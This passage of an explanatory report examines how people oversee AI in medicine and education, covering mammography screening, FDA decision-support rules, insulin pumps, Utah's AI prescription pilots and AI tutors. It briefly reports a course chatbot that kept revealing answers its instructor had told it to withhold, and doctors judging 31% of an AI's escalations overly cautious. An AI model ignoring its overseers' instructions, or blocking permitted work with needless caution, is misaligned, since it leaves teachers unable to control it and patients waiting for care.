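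Standard double reading found 73.8% of the cancers, and AI-supported reading found significantly more, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. In earlier results from the trial, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of detected cancers by 29%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Together, these figures imply that AI-supported reading found about 80% of cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so the extra detections alone don't show how many women benefited. The interval cancers are better evidence because they are the ones screening failed to find.

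The result describes how the AI and radiologists performed together, and doesn't show that a radiologist would notice when the AI was wrong about a particular image. The AI also did two jobs that need different controls. A mark on the image is a recommendation that the radiologist can check and reject. But the decision to send an image to one reader instead of two takes effect unless someone reverses it. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, the patient loses a second radiologist who might have caught it. So the single reader needs an easy way to ask for a second opinion, and the screening programme needs to be able to change the cut-off or return every image to double reading.

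Radiologists get very little practice at catching the AI's mistakes. At the rate in the AI group, screening misses one such cancer for about every 645 women, and the radiologist may not hear of it for up to two years. RAPS illustrates the resulting overtrust with a partly automated car that drives 100,000 km before its first accident, by which time the driver may have stopped paying attention. A radiologist could guard against overtrust by recording an opinion before looking at the AI's marks, though this would take up some of the time the AI saves.

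Some scans need a quick response. Gaube and colleagues give the example of AI that looks for bleeding in head scans. An emergency doctor may have to act on the result at once, and a senior radiologist's later audit would come too late for that patient.

### Can a clinician check the reasons?

The FDA's test for decision-support software comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016. Software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

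1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

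The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends ways to meet the fourth criterion. The developer should state who the software is for, what information it needs, how the algorithm works in general terms, what data it is based on and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. All this should be in plain language, even if the algorithm is complex or secret, and without so much detail that it overwhelms the clinician. Developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

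Doctors can realistically review the recommendations of a simple tool. If software warns that a patient with asthma should not take a certain type of beta blocker, a doctor can look up the drug and see why. A sepsis score that combines 115 pieces of information, as Bayesian Health's does, is much harder to check. The doctor can read that blood pressure and heart rate contributed to the flag, but can't work out whether the model weighed them correctly. The doctor can still examine the patient and form a separate opinion, but this tests only the model's conclusion, not its reasoning.

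Image models fail the first criterion, so the FDA never applies the fourth to them. It treats them as devices and reviews the product, which is probably sensible, since a radiologist can't inspect the calculations in a neural network. But clearance depends on how the product performs across many patients, and the radiologist still has to judge each image. The radiologist can check a spot the model has marked and decide that it is a harmless cyst, but when the model misses a tumour, there is no mark to prompt a check.

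Under the FDA's guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase in urgent situations. A doctor might give antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert, or do nothing in the first hour because no alert appears.

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FDA moved the rule about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. In the guidance's examples, developers may avoid FDA enforcement if their software predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. They may also avoid it for software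 that advises on chronic back pain or estimates survival a year after a lung transplant, but not for software that advises on back pain after an accident or estimates the risk of death during an operation.

The time horizon of a prediction is only a rough guide to how long a clinician has to act. An alert predicting sepsis within 24 hours may leave a nurse ten hours or only two. Reviewing it could take five minutes on a calm ward, but a nurse with six other patients waiting may not have five minutes. A hospital can check whether staff have enough time by measuring how long they take to respond to alerts and comparing that with how early the alerts come.

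Software that fails the test can stay on the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device, usually by asking for evidence of how well it works. Clinicians still need to check the output of software regulated this way. For example, the sepsis flag went through the FDA's process, and its users still have to examine the patient each time.

### Advice from a language model

A doctor who asks a language model about a patient can usually spend as much time on the answer as on any other consultation. The answer may confidently propose a diagnosis, explain it and suggest a treatment. This gives the doctor more to review than a sepsis flag does, but the model also generates the explanation, which may not match how it reached its recommendation. The doctor therefore has to check the claims against something else, such as the drug's label, a guideline or the patient.

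The FDA's guidance doesn't set separate criteria for language models, but several of its examples resemble tasks that doctors give these models. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Naming a single drug would normally fail the third criterion, which covers options for the doctor to consider, not directives. The FDA says it won't enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Another example is software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, with a diagnosis based on guidelines, for a professional to revise and finalise. If the software uses information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources, it remains a device under FDA oversight. This condition could be hard for a general-purpose chatbot to meet,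 because its answers may draw on almost anything in its training data.

Checking sources catches only some errors. Suppose a doctor asks about a patient's cough and the model recommends treatment for pneumonia, giving the correct dose and citing a real guideline. If the patient actually has a blood clot in the lung, every statement about pneumonia could be accurate and the advice would still be dangerous. Nothing in the answer would prompt the doctor to consider a clot. A doctor who writes down two or three possible diagnoses before asking can compare the answer with them.

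The model's answer also depends on what the doctor typed. If the question leaves out a penicillin allergy, the model may recommend penicillin for reasons that look sound. The FDA's advice to show missing information is useful here because a line reading "No allergy information provided" would direct the doctor to the gap, while a long explanation of the drug's benefits might not.

Patients who use such tools have a harder task, since most can't judge medical reasoning. The FDA counts software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or carers as a device, though it chooses not to regulate some low-risk products. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes assessing risk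 by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, supports this approach. It notes that these products range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders.

The first of those two measures can be misleading if it is applied only to the software. A model that only drafts orders has little independence by design, but in practice it has a great deal if the doctor signs forty drafts an hour without reading them. Hospitals could check for this by tracking how often doctors change the drafts and how long they keep each one open before signing.

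### Keeping the skill to disagree

All these safeguards depend on the clinician being able to do the job without the AI. A doctor has to be able to recognise sepsis to overrule a sepsis flag, as a radiologist has to be able to read a mammogram to disagree with the AI's mark on it. RAPS warns that automation leads to a loss of skill in some circumstances, and may require more training and more highly skilled users than the manual task did.

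Lost skill is hard to notice while the AI is working. For example, a radiologist might find 75 of every 100 cancers alone and 80 with AI. After several years of constant AI use, the radiologist might find only 65 alone but still find 80 with AI, so the screening results would look the same. If the software then failed for a week, the radiologist would find 15 fewer cancers per 100 than usual, compared with five fewer before the skill declined.

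Failures of this kind are easier to handle because everyone knows the software is down, and the clinic can postpone some appointments or bring in a second reader. When the AI keeps running but makes mistakes, staff get no notice that they need the fallback. Gaube and colleagues consider detecting a system's errors more demanding than taking over when it fails. A clinician who has lost the skill to work without the AI is worse at both and also slower, and the delay matters most when patients can come to harm quickly. Younger doctors who trained with the AI from the start may never have developed that skill.

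It is also hard to prove that AI caused a decline in doctors' unaided performance. A clinic can compare its doctors' unaided results before and after it adopted AI, but its patients, equipment and workload may also have changed, and doctors may now work without AI mainly on certain kinds of cases. Randomly assigning clinicians to use AI or not, then testing both groups without it, would give more convincing evidence, but detecting a slow decline would take years.

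A hospital can check its own staff before that evidence arrives. It could have radiologists read some mammograms without AI every month. Ordinary sessions would reveal little because they would contain few cancers (the MASAI figures imply fewer than one per 100 women screened). The hospital would have to mix in old images with known cancers and count how many the radiologists still find.

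## What must a medical AI system allow when it acts on its own?

A medical AI system that acts on its own must let people set limits on it in advance and continue the treatment without it. An off switch alone is not enough, because a patient whose insulin pump stops may be in as much danger as one whose pump delivers too much.

RAPS uses the term "supervisory control" for a device that senses, decides and acts while a person watches and can step in. If nobody can step in quickly enough, the device is under no control. Many devices are hybrids. For example, the user of an automated insulin system can turn off its dosing software at any time but can't take back a dose.

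### How automated insulin delivery works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose in the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to seizures and death. Several hours without insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. An automated system tries to avoid both by repeating a loop:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. Its readings lag a few minutes behind the blood.
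2. An algorithm predicts glucose over the next half hour or hour from recent readings and doses.
3. The algorithm calculates a dose within preset limits.
4. A pump delivers the insulin under the skin.
5. The insulin starts to work after about 15 minutes and continues for several hours, while the sensor picks up its effect.

The pump can't remove insulin once it has delivered it, so the limits in step 3 are important. Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ delivers 60% of the calculated dose as an automatic correction, up to 6 units and at most once an hour. For example, if the algorithm predicts a glucose level of 230 mg/dL, the target is 110, and each unit lowers this user's glucose by 40, the full correction would be 3 units, so the pump gives 1.8.

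If the sensor was wrong and the level was really 110, those 1.8 units of insulin could lower it to 38, which is dangerously low. Suspending a background supply of 1 unit an hour would take nearly two hours to withhold that much. Sugar raises the level in about 15 minutes, but the patient has to eat it.

Most of these dosing algorithms use conventional control engineering, not machine learning. Control-IQ and Insulet's Omnipod 5 predict glucose with mathematical models. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses a formula that responds to the gap between glucose and its target, along with a set of rules for corrections. Omnipod 5 also adapts to its user's recent insulin needs, but the method itself is fixed. The control requirements would be much the same if a neural network calculated the dose.

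### What the FDA requires of the dosing software

The FDA calls this software an "interoperable automated glycemic controller", although in ISO/IEC's terms the controller is usually the patient. Tandem asked the FDA to classify Control-IQ in 2019. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the resulting rules, called special controls, which apply to later products of the same type.

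| Special control | What it helps with |
|---|---|
| The software uses only suitable sensors and pumps, normally ones the FDA has cleared for the purpose | An unreliable sensor can't drive the doses |
| Therapy stays safe when devices lose contact and when they reconnect | The software doesn't keep dosing on an old reading |
| Devices share their battery level, remaining insulin, sensor life and faults | The system can warn the user before something runs out |
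| The system records commands, confirmations, alarms, faults and lost connections | Investigators can work out which part failed |
| The maker tests whether users can operate the system safely, and has a training plan | The user knows how to take over |

The rules set no maximum dose and no time limit for missing data. Each maker proposes its own design, and the FDA decides whether it is adequate.

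Omnipod 5 allows 20 minutes without sensor data, or about four missed readings. It then switches to a limited mode that gives no more than the user's preset background insulin, according to a clearance summary published by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives. This is convenient at night, but it can cause trouble if the user has injected insulin with a pen in the meantime, because the software may have no record of the injection.

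Before exercise, the user can also select an Activity setting that reduces insulin and raises the target to 150 mg/dL. In manual mode, the algorithm is off and the pump follows the user's settings, according to the FDA (2025) clearance documents.

Simpler software only suspends and resumes insulin delivery. Medtronic's version has no screen, so users see its alarms and change its settings through the pump or a phone app, according to FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026). A user who silences the phone overnight may therefore miss some warnings.

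### When stopping is the danger

Tandem's Mobi insulin pump has a small motor that vibrates to alert the user. A software fault made some pumps falsely detect a failure in this motor. Those pumps then stopped delivering insulin, ended the sensor session and cut off the phone app, according to a copy of the FDA recall record. Dunne reports in *FDA issues recall notice for Tandem Mobi insulin pumps* that the fault affected more than 17,700 pumps in the United States.

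Shutting down can be dangerous even when a pump can't warn its user. These pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a user who sleeps through the shutdown has no slower insulin to fall back on. The FDA put this recall in Class I, its most serious category. It put another Tandem fault, which could cause an unexpected automatic correction dose and hypoglycaemia, in Class II, according to the FDA record. The classes also reflect how likely serious harm is, so they don't prove that stopping is worse in general, but they do show that a pump's designers can't assume it is safe when off.

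The software cannot detect some faults when they occur. According to another FDA record, Medtronic found that its MiniMed pumps can deliver too much insulin when the pump is higher than the place where the tube enters the body, and too little when it is lower. The software could send the right command and log it correctly, yet the error would appear only in later glucose readings, after the insulin had begun to act.

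The fallback therefore has to work without the pump. When Insulet recalled some Omnipod 5 pods in March 2026, the FDA advised people who ran short to ask their health care provider about other ways to take insulin, in a notice titled *Insulin Pump Recall*. A patient who has pens, a finger-prick meter and the knowledge to use them can manage if the pump fails, but one who has relied on automation for years may have forgotten the doses.

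### Would a person in the loop make it safer?

The patient is usually the only person who can intervene in time. A doctor may set the limits and review the records every few months, but the patient is there when the alarm sounds and can eat sugar or replace a blocked tube. A parent has to do this for a young child.

Requiring the user to approve every dose would be impractical, because the system takes a reading every five minutes and makes up to 288 dosing decisions a day, many while the user is asleep. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) compared Control-IQ with a sensor and pump that didn't automate dosing in this way. Among 168 participants, those using Control-IQ went from spending 61% of the day in the target glucose range to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%.

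People can also make the loop less safe. A frustrated user who sees a high reading may add a dose by hand before earlier insulin has taken full effect. An hour or two later, the doses act together and glucose falls too far.

RAPS makes a similar argument about a machine-learning robot for eye surgery. At the speed and precision required, a surgeon may not know enough about the robot's state to intervene well, so it may be safer to take the surgeon out of the immediate loop. Supervision would then mean continuous oversight and later review of results, for single patients and for groups.

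This argument depends on evidence that the machine does better at the moments when a person would have stepped in, which a good average result doesn't establish. Later review can't help a patient whose eye the robot has already damaged, so the robot still needs automatic limits and a safe way to withdraw its instruments. People also sometimes have information the machine lacks. An insulin user, for example, knows about a planned run or a stomach bug before any sensor can detect it. That is a good reason to leave the target, the mode and the mealtime information to the user while the software handles the small doses in between.

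### Diagnosing eye disease without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which uses machine learning to look for this damage in photographs taken at an ordinary clinic. No eye specialist has to check the result. The patient either gets a referral or hears that the test was negative and should be repeated in 12 months.

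Nothing here moves quickly enough to need an emergency stop. Control comes mostly before and after the diagnosis:

- The software refuses photographs that are too poor to judge, and the operator takes new ones. If those fail too, the patient needs an eye specialist.
- The authorised use covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease. People who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss should go straight to a specialist.
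- A positive result leads to an examination, so a specialist can correct a false alarm before any treatment.

In the pivotal trial, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose eyes could be assessed by the reference method.

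At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 healthy patients, but the specialists would catch those errors. The 13 missed patients would go home reassured, with no doctor having looked at their photographs. Their main protection is the next test, so the 12-month reminder is part of the control arrangements.

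A referral is also useless if the patient doesn't go. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye test at their clinic or to the usual referral for an eye examination. Everyone in the AI group completed the test, while only 22% of the referral group completed the examination. But of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result, only 16 saw an eye specialist afterward. The clinic could improve on that by booking the appointment before the patient leaves.

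Retinal AI is becoming routine enough for separate payment rules. In July 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, proposed a new payment category for software-based services that would include it, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which generative AI from Doctronic handles prescription renewals. State and federal law don't allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026).

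Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. It sends complicated or conflicting cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

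The original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances, and the company also excluded injectables. The list still ranged from vitamin E to flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug with a much narrower margin for error, and the same three stages of review applied to both. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a newer Utah pilot by Nolla Health, with similar stages, in which AI writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

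| When a doctor reviews | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, in every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, in a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious.

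For 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor approved. In the third stage, a 5–10% sample would on average include one or two of those 22. The sample could show that the system was getting worse over time, but it would do little to protect the other 20 or so patients, some of whom might take an unsuitable drug for 90 days.

The figures come from a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring about the AI's judgement, but less so about whether it asks the right questions, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, two doctors could agree with it and all three would be wrong. Access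 to the patient's health record would help, and the slides list better record access and an independent evaluation among the improvements to the pilot.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. Officials declined, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) objected to the next step, arguing that agreement rates alone can't show the tool can safely work on its own. It asked for independent evidence on what the AI misses and whether it wrongly approves or denies refills.

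Wrong denials matter because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Under the agreement, if the software can't match a patient to a prescription, it apologises and gives an email address for technical support. That stops the AI safely but doesn't get the patient the drug. A better fallback would be a doctor who responds before the patient runs out of pills.

The state reported no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, although outside testers found that the system was potentially vulnerable to deliberate manipulation by users. The state's later agreements are stricter. To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors and catch every case in which a patient shouldn't have the drug, according to Holland & Knight. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the 95% threshold if the two measures are comparable. KPCW's *Utah's new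 agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that a third refill pilot, by August AI, will use a new formula to sort drugs by risk.

### When the software changes after approval

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many escalations too cautious. That may be right, but the reviews so far cover only the system before tuning. A looser version could approve some cases that the old one sensibly sent to a doctor, so its renewals should again be reviewed before they reach the pharmacy.

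For medical devices, the FDA has a way to deal with such changes ahead of time. A maker normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a law of December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

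1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the FDA to assess.
2. A protocol for making them, covering the data, any retraining, the tests, the results required and how the update reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to support a second camera. Its protocol could require the software to detect at least 85% of cases of the disease in a test on 1,000 new patients. If the software detects only 82%, the maker can't release the update under the plan. The maker also couldn't use the plan to start diagnosing glaucoma, because that would be a new intended use.

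Tests before release can still miss a fault that appears only in one combination of devices. Tandem's unexpected correction doses occurred in particular software versions when the pump was paired with the Dexcom G7 sensor. To find such a fault, a maker needs records that show the software version and connected devices for each event, because an average over all pumps could hide it.

The law lets the FDA require that a plan include notification if the device doesn't work as intended after a change. Someone has to notice the failure first, which is harder with eye-screening software than with a pump. If referrals fall from 17% of patients to 12% after an update, the patients may be healthier or the software may be missing disease. A specialist would have to examine a sample of the photographs the software marked negative to find out.

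Reversing a bad update means restoring the earlier version, so the maker has to keep it and check that it still works with current sensors or cameras. Insulin pump users may need to switch to manual mode until the repair arrives. An eye clinic could probably go back to the old software in a day, but it would then have to find and retest the patients the faulty version had cleared.

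## What should teachers and students be able to change or overturn?

Teachers and students need to be able to adjust AI that teaches. When AI assesses students, they need a way to overturn a wrong result before it does damage. If a tutoring program explains fractions badly, the teacher can adjust it and the program can try again the next day. A wrong exam grade has to be corrected faster, because a university may give the student's place to someone else within days. Some software both teaches and assesses. If a tutoring program's estimate of a student's ability also decides which maths class the student joins, the student needs to be able to appeal that decision as well as adjust the program.

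### What a student can steer

Programs that choose exercises usually keep a learner model, an estimate of what the student has mastered. They update it after each answer and pick the next exercises to match. A student might control the difficulty of those exercises, the goal they work toward, or the estimate itself. An open learner model shows students the estimate, and some versions let them dispute it. Disputing the estimate helps a student who understands the topic but guessed five answers out of boredom and would otherwise get easy exercises for a week. But a student who prefers easy exercises can also dispute it to get a lower estimate.

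*Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets students control only the difficulty of their exercises. The program picks three exercises at a time, and students can use a slider to make the next three easier or harder. A display beside the slider shows how their estimated level would change if they solved all three correctly. Students can't change that estimate directly.

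The researchers developed this design in four small rounds in Belgium. They began with a discussion among three teachers and six people from education technology companies, then watched six adolescents use an early version. After two focus groups with seven teachers and education specialists, they added the slider and watched six seventh-graders use it. All six understood the slider immediately, and five liked it best with the display. One said an encouraging message had led them to pick harder exercises, "because otherwise you always choose easier".

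The early version also explained why the program had chosen each exercise. Most of the adolescents showed little interest in the explanations, and one thought the dots on the chart represented other students rather than exercises. The teachers thought the explanations would be more useful to themselves than to students, for instance when a parent asks why a child has to do a particular exercise. Some teachers also doubted that young students could choose their own topics sensibly. The study shows that adolescents can use a slider, but not whether they set it well, because it recorded reactions and did not measure learning.

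An algorithm may be better at setting difficulty than a fixed plan. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes a trial in which close to 800 Taiwanese high school students learned to program with the same AI tutor, which withheld answers. Students did better on the final exam if an algorithm kept adjusting the difficulty of their exercises than if they worked from easy to hard in a fixed order. The trial had no group that chose its own difficulty. Given how little is known, it would be sensible to start the difficulty slider at the algorithm's choice and let the student move it a limited distance.

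Older students may want to control a whole study plan. Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested PlanGlow, which uses a language model to write a plan with daily tasks and videos, based on the student's subject, goal, current level and available time. The student can edit the entries, swap a video for another or ask for changes in a chat. Twenty-four university students each tried PlanGlow, Khan Academy's AI tutor Khanmigo, and a simpler system based on the same model as PlanGlow.

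The students rated PlanGlow above both alternatives for efficiently producing the plan they wanted and for checking that study materials were valid. They also found it easier than Khanmigo for creating a plan and finding other materials. But their ratings of how easily they could revise a plan did not differ significantly, although editing was one of PlanGlow's main features. Only two of the 24 students edited their entries in the finished plan, whereas participants looked at alternative videos about six times each on average. They seem to have preferred choosing from ready-made options to rewriting the plan. The study did not measure whether they learned more.

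### When students can get the answer

A student who can get the answer to any exercise has a lot of control over an AI tutor but may learn less from it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that answered freely, some with a version that gave hints, and the rest without AI. All of them then took a test without help.

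KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, compared with students who had no AI:

| Chatbot during practice | Practice problems solved | Test score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answers freely | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Gives hints | 127% more | No difference |

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the first chatbot as a crutch. That chatbot was also wrong about half the time, while the one that gave hints instead of answers had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Some of the harm may therefore have come from the first chatbot's errors. But even the students who got good hints learned no more than those who practised alone, despite solving more than twice as many problems.

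The students who did worse on the test didn't think the chatbot had harmed their learning. This is a strong argument for letting teachers limit how much of the answer an AI tutor gives, since students who can't detect the harm have no reason to change the setting themselves.

Limiting access to an AI tutor doesn't always help students. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with a textbook and an AI tutor throughout, or with a textbook and a tutor that became available only after a period of independent reading. Those with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. The students were adults who were paid for good results, and the restriction was on when they could use the tutor, not on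 what it would tell them. A rule that suits 15-year-olds doing exercises could easily be wrong for these students.

The wider evidence is also mixed. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), a Stanford review of 52 studies found that students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice problems than when they used it to complete their work, but neither use helped consistently.

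### What a teacher can steer

A teacher can choose the material that an AI tutor draws on, decide when it offers help and how much of the answer it gives, and monitor what students ask. These settings have to work in practice. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) includes interviews with instructors who had built their own AI tools. One had told a chatbot not to reveal the answers to discussion questions, but it kept revealing them even after the instructor rewrote the instructions several times. In ISO/IEC terms, this instructor had a control point that didn't reliably change the system's state. A teacher's most dependable control may be the power to withhold a tool, as another instructor did when a planned tool's answers weren't accurate enough and there was no time to improve them.

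Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves every message. In a British trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15, an AI drafted replies to maths questions and human tutors could revise each one before sending it. Students taught this way later solved 66.2% of problems on a new topic, compared with 60.7% for students who chatted with human tutors alone, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). The tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts with few or no edits.

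Only five of the AI's 3,617 messages contained factual errors, yet the tutors made larger changes to roughly 900. Most of those changes must have been about something else, such as tone or how much help to give. The trial doesn't show whether the changes were worth the tutors' time, because no group of students received the drafts unedited.

Teachers can also control what happens after a mistake. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested a rule that students must answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The trial covered more than 6,000 American middle-school students, some using an AI tutor and some using ordinary practice software. A week later, the rule alone had not improved learning. Combining the rule with the AI tutor produced the most promising results, though the gains were only marginally significant.

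These settings matter only if students use the tutor. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, researchers configured Khanmigo to coach students rather than give them answers. *One Click Away* reports that maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as with the same practice program without AI. Nearly all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI literacy tutor in which working with a human helper in the room added one to four minutes of use a week, but use remained low.

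### Why did AI help in Sierra Leone and not in Maryland?

Two recent trials appear to show that AI works when teachers lead. In June, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had improved maths results in 12 Sierra Leonean schools. In October, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reported that an AI tutor built into course websites had lowered grades at the University of Maryland.

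In Sierra Leone, researchers randomly assigned 24 of 48 classrooms to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teachers wrote the learning objectives and opening questions. In each lesson they introduced the topic, had students work on it in pairs with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. Gemini usually asked a guiding question and gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Students who were already good at maths gained the most.

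The Maryland instructors also had considerable control. They chose the tutor's course materials, set it either to instruct directly or to act as a tutor, and could adapt their teaching to the questions students asked it. But students decided whether to use it, and few chose to.

| | Sierra Leone | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, mostly in their early teens | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Subject | Maths | Many, from sciences to humanities |
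| What the teacher controlled | The whole lesson, including when students used AI | The tutor's materials and mode |
| Use | About 15 hours per classroom | About 15% of students with access ever used it |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons without Gemini | Similar courses without the tutor |
| Measure | A separate maths test | Final course grades |
| Result | 0.258 standard deviations higher | 0.37 lower in sections of the same course |

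The cases in the table differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to teacher control alone. The students in Sierra Leone got devices, a partner and a new lesson format along with Gemini, and any of these might have helped. They also used the AI in class, whereas a student in Maryland could open the tutor an hour before a deadline. Maryland students sought information, explanations or solutions in almost three quarters of their requests to the tutor, and feedback on their own work in 0.7%.

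The Maryland tutor may not have lowered grades by teaching badly. Grades in the sections with access were 4.12 points lower out of 100, and 14.63% of the students used the tutor at least once, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report. If those students accounted for the whole drop, they would have lost about 28 points each on average, which is hard to believe because about 40% of them used it only once. The university's provost suggests that offering the tutor may have signalled that AI was acceptable, which led students to use other chatbots, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). If so, no setting inside the tutor would have prevented the harm. Across all courses, including those without an exact match, the estimated fall was smaller and not statistically significant at the 5% level.

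The best evidence for giving teachers control comes from a trial of 7,200 students at 19 universities. Li and colleagues asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned classes to start using them at once or wait a term. They measured learning with supervised exams taken without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

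The result is encouraging, but the instructors had volunteered and received training and technical help. No class used a centrally designed tutor with the same support, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from control and how much from having a well-supported tool. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer, but the trial was too small to show whether this requirement contributed to the result.

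### England's standards for AI in schools

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026) includes some of these controls. The guidance covers products for schools and colleges and updates a 2025 version. Some of the standards deal with harmful content, privacy and security. A product should keep its filters working throughout a conversation, record what students do, and alert staff to signs of danger. Administrators should be able to give different users different permissions, and students shouldn't be able to use prompts to bypass the product's restrictions.

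The 2026 version added standards on children's thinking and emotional development. Under these standards, products should encourage students to make their own effort and give help in steps, rather than giving a complete answer by default. This fits the Turkish experiment, although the hints there only prevented harm and did not improve test scores. A school could check a product against this standard by having a teacher pose as a student who types "just tell me" ten times.

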